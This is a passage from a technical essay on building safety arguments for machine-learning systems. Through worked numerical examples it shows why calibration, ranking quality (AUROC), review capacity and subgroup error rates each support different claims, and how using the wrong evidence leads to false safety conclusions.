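When another part of the system uses the error probability in a calculation, its numerical value matters. Suppose a missed error costs €100, and the operator can pay €20 for a check that always finds any error in an output. Checking is worthwhile if the error probability is above 0.20.

| Score | Outputs checked | Cost of checks | Cost of missed errors | Total cost |
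|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| B | 2,000 | €40,000 | €16,000 | €56,000 |
| C | 0 | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |

An operator who used A would correctly forecast the cost of missed errors but could not reduce it. B saves €44,000 because its resolution lets the operator identify the outputs worth checking. C has the same resolution, but its stated probabilities are all below 0.20, so the operator checks nothing. Calibration is therefore necessary if the operator uses the stated probabilities without adjusting them, and resolution determines how much the operator can gain from the forecasts.

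Even perfect calibration may not be sufficient if the harm differs between outputs. Suppose an error costs €1,000 in B's upper group and €10 in its lower group. The actual cost of the errors is then

$$840\times€1{,}000+160\times€10=€841{,}600.$$

B gives exactly this forecast. With A, the operator would multiply every possible loss by 0.10 and forecast €208,000, about a quarter of the true figure. A is calibrated over all outputs, but errors are more common where they do more harm. For the forecast to be right in general, the stated probabilities must match the error rates at each level of harm.

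Calculations that combine several outputs also require information about whether the errors are independent. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right 80% of the time, in a system that takes the majority verdict over a series of camera frames. If the errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time. If each error affected all five frames, for example because of the same shadow, the majority would be right only 80% of the time. The single-frame error probability of 0.20 is correct in both cases. In the traffic-sign study discussed earlier, voting reduced the error rate by less than a third, so independence would have been a poor assumption.

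The developer needs a reliability diagram from fresh outputs to support this kind of claim, and should report overstated and understated risks separately. If the calculation only has to show that risk stays below a limit, the stated probabilities can be cautious upper bounds, like those of an uncertainty wrapper. Small probabilities are the hardest to support. To show that a group's error rate is at most 0.001, a developer needs to test about 3,000 outputs from that group, even if the test finds no errors.

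### A limited amount of human review

If reviewers can check 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs, the score has to rank as many errors as possible among the 2,000 most doubtful. Reviewers would see 840 of the 1,000 errors with B or C, and about 200 with A. Calibration makes no difference, because the function sends the 2,000 most doubtful outputs to review whatever their stated probabilities are.

AUROC is again an incomplete guide because only the ranking around the review limit matters. Score D, which assigned 400 errors an error probability of 1 and every other output 0.0625, has a lower AUROC than B. Reviewers who check 400 outputs would find 400 errors using D and about 168 using B. If they check 2,000, they would find about 500 using D and 840 using B. D is better when reviewers can check fewer than about 1,050 outputs.

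The right test is to rank a sample of checked outputs by score and measure what share of its errors are among the outputs that would go to review. The sample must also include outputs that would not go to review, because the reviewers' records after deployment cover only the errors they received. An operator who used B would learn that 42% of the reviewed outputs were wrong, but not that another 160 errors were never reviewed.

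Fixing the number of reviews also has different consequences from fixing the threshold when conditions change. Suppose label shift doubles the error rate to 20%, and B's upper group grows to about 2,711 outputs. With a fixed threshold, the function would send them all to the reviewers, and 4.4% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. If the reviewers could still check only 2,000 outputs, they would see about 1,240 of the 2,000 errors, and about 9.5% of the unreviewed outputs would be wrong. A safety case that relies on human review therefore needs spare review capacity or a rule for handling the outputs that reviewers can't check.

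Reviewers make mistakes too. Hawkins and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among the human factors that a developer should consider when setting requirements. If the reviewers recognised 80% of the errors they saw, they would correct 672 of B's 840, and 328 errors would remain in total.

Sicking and colleagues describe a stricter goal for a model that labels texts and hands difficult ones to a person. The results should be as good as if people had labelled everything. People label the difficult texts in either case, so the comparison depends only on the texts the model keeps. Suppose that human annotators would mislabel 300 of 10,000 texts, 200 of them in B's upper group and 100 in its lower group. The model mislabels 2% of the texts it keeps, which is below the annotators' overall error rate of 3% but above their rate of 1.25% on those same texts.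 The combined system therefore makes 360 errors instead of 300 and misses the goal. The developer would have to measure the annotators' error rate on the texts the model keeps to discover this.

### Particular groups and situations

A patient or driver may want to know whether the stated probability holds for people like them or in the current weather. Calibration over all outputs does not establish that it does, as A's grouping loss showed.

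Miscalibration in a small group is especially easy to miss. Hawkins and colleagues cite an analysis of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, which found that 93.6% of the patients in the training data were men. If a test set had the same proportions, a hypothetical model that gave every prediction a 10% probability of error could be wrong in 9% of its predictions for men and 24.6% for women. Its overall error rate would be 10% and its ECE would be zero, but a woman's risk of a wrong prediction would be about two and a half times the stated 10%.

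To support a claim about a group, the developer has to compare stated and observed rates within that group, in a sample large enough to be informative. The amount of data needed grows quickly when the claim covers combinations of conditions. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a system reads 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, giving 16,856 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate in a single combination is at most 1% takes 299 images without an error. Covering every combination would take about 5 million images. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't have complete data, but they expect the developer to identify the gaps and explain why they are not a problem.

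Uncertainty wrappers suit these claims better than a single overall score because they estimate a separate bound for each set of operating conditions. But each bound applies to its set as a whole. Gerber and colleagues describe how a pedestrian detector's estimate might jump as the distance to the pedestrian increases from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, because the two distances fall on different sides of a boundary in the tree. The estimates are still statistically valid for the two sets, but they don't show the risk at each distance within a set.

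Regulators face the same problem when a developer wants to use an approved system somewhere else. Under EASA guidance, an applicant who moves an approved machine-learning model from one airport to another must revisit the collection, labelling and verification of its data for the new operating conditions. An applicant who reuses a model for a new purpose should also assess whether it meets that purpose's performance requirements. An applicant who has shown that a model is calibrated at the first airport would likewise need new evidence that it is calibrated at the second.

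### Evidence for the wrong claim

A safety argument can fail even if all its measurements are correct. Suppose a hospital requires that at most 5% of the answers released by an AI system are wrong, and the developer argues as follows:

1. The system attaches a confidence score to each answer.
2. A test on 10,000 answers found that the score was perfectly calibrated.
3. The safety function sends the least confident 20% of answers to a doctor.
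4. Therefore, at most 5% of the released answers are wrong.

With A, the first three statements are true if the function breaks ties at random, but 10% of the released answers are wrong. The argument depends on wrong answers getting lower confidence than correct ones, which the calibration test did not measure. The developer could fix the argument by counting errors among the answers that the function would release. That count would reveal the errors in A's released answers and support the conclusion for B.

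The opposite mistake is to present discrimination as evidence that the stated probabilities are the right size. Suppose a developer reports C's AUROC of 0.86, and an insurer then uses C's stated probabilities to decide how much money to set aside for errors. The ranking is as good as the developer reported, but the insurer would set aside less than a tenth of what the errors cost.

The same scores show how other substitutions fail:

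| Evidence | Claim | Score | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average stated error probability is 0.9% | At most 1% of outputs are wrong | C | 10% are wrong |
| ECE is zero | Reviewing 20% of outputs catches most errors | A | Reviewers see 20% of the errors |
| ECE is zero | The stated risk is right for each type of input | A | The actual risks are 2% and 42%, not 10% |
| AUROC is 0.86 | Outputs with a stated error probability below 0.05 are safe to accept at a 5% limit | C | The function accepts everything, and 10% are wrong |

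These mistakes are easy to overlook because the evidence comes from the right system and test set, and the measure is well regarded. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on one measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Adding more measures doesn't help if none of them fits the claim. A developer who reported C's AUROC and A's ECE would have two excellent results, but no single score that achieves both.

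A reviewer can check an argument by asking whether score A or score C could have produced the same evidence. If either could, and the claim would be false for that score, the developer needs a different test.
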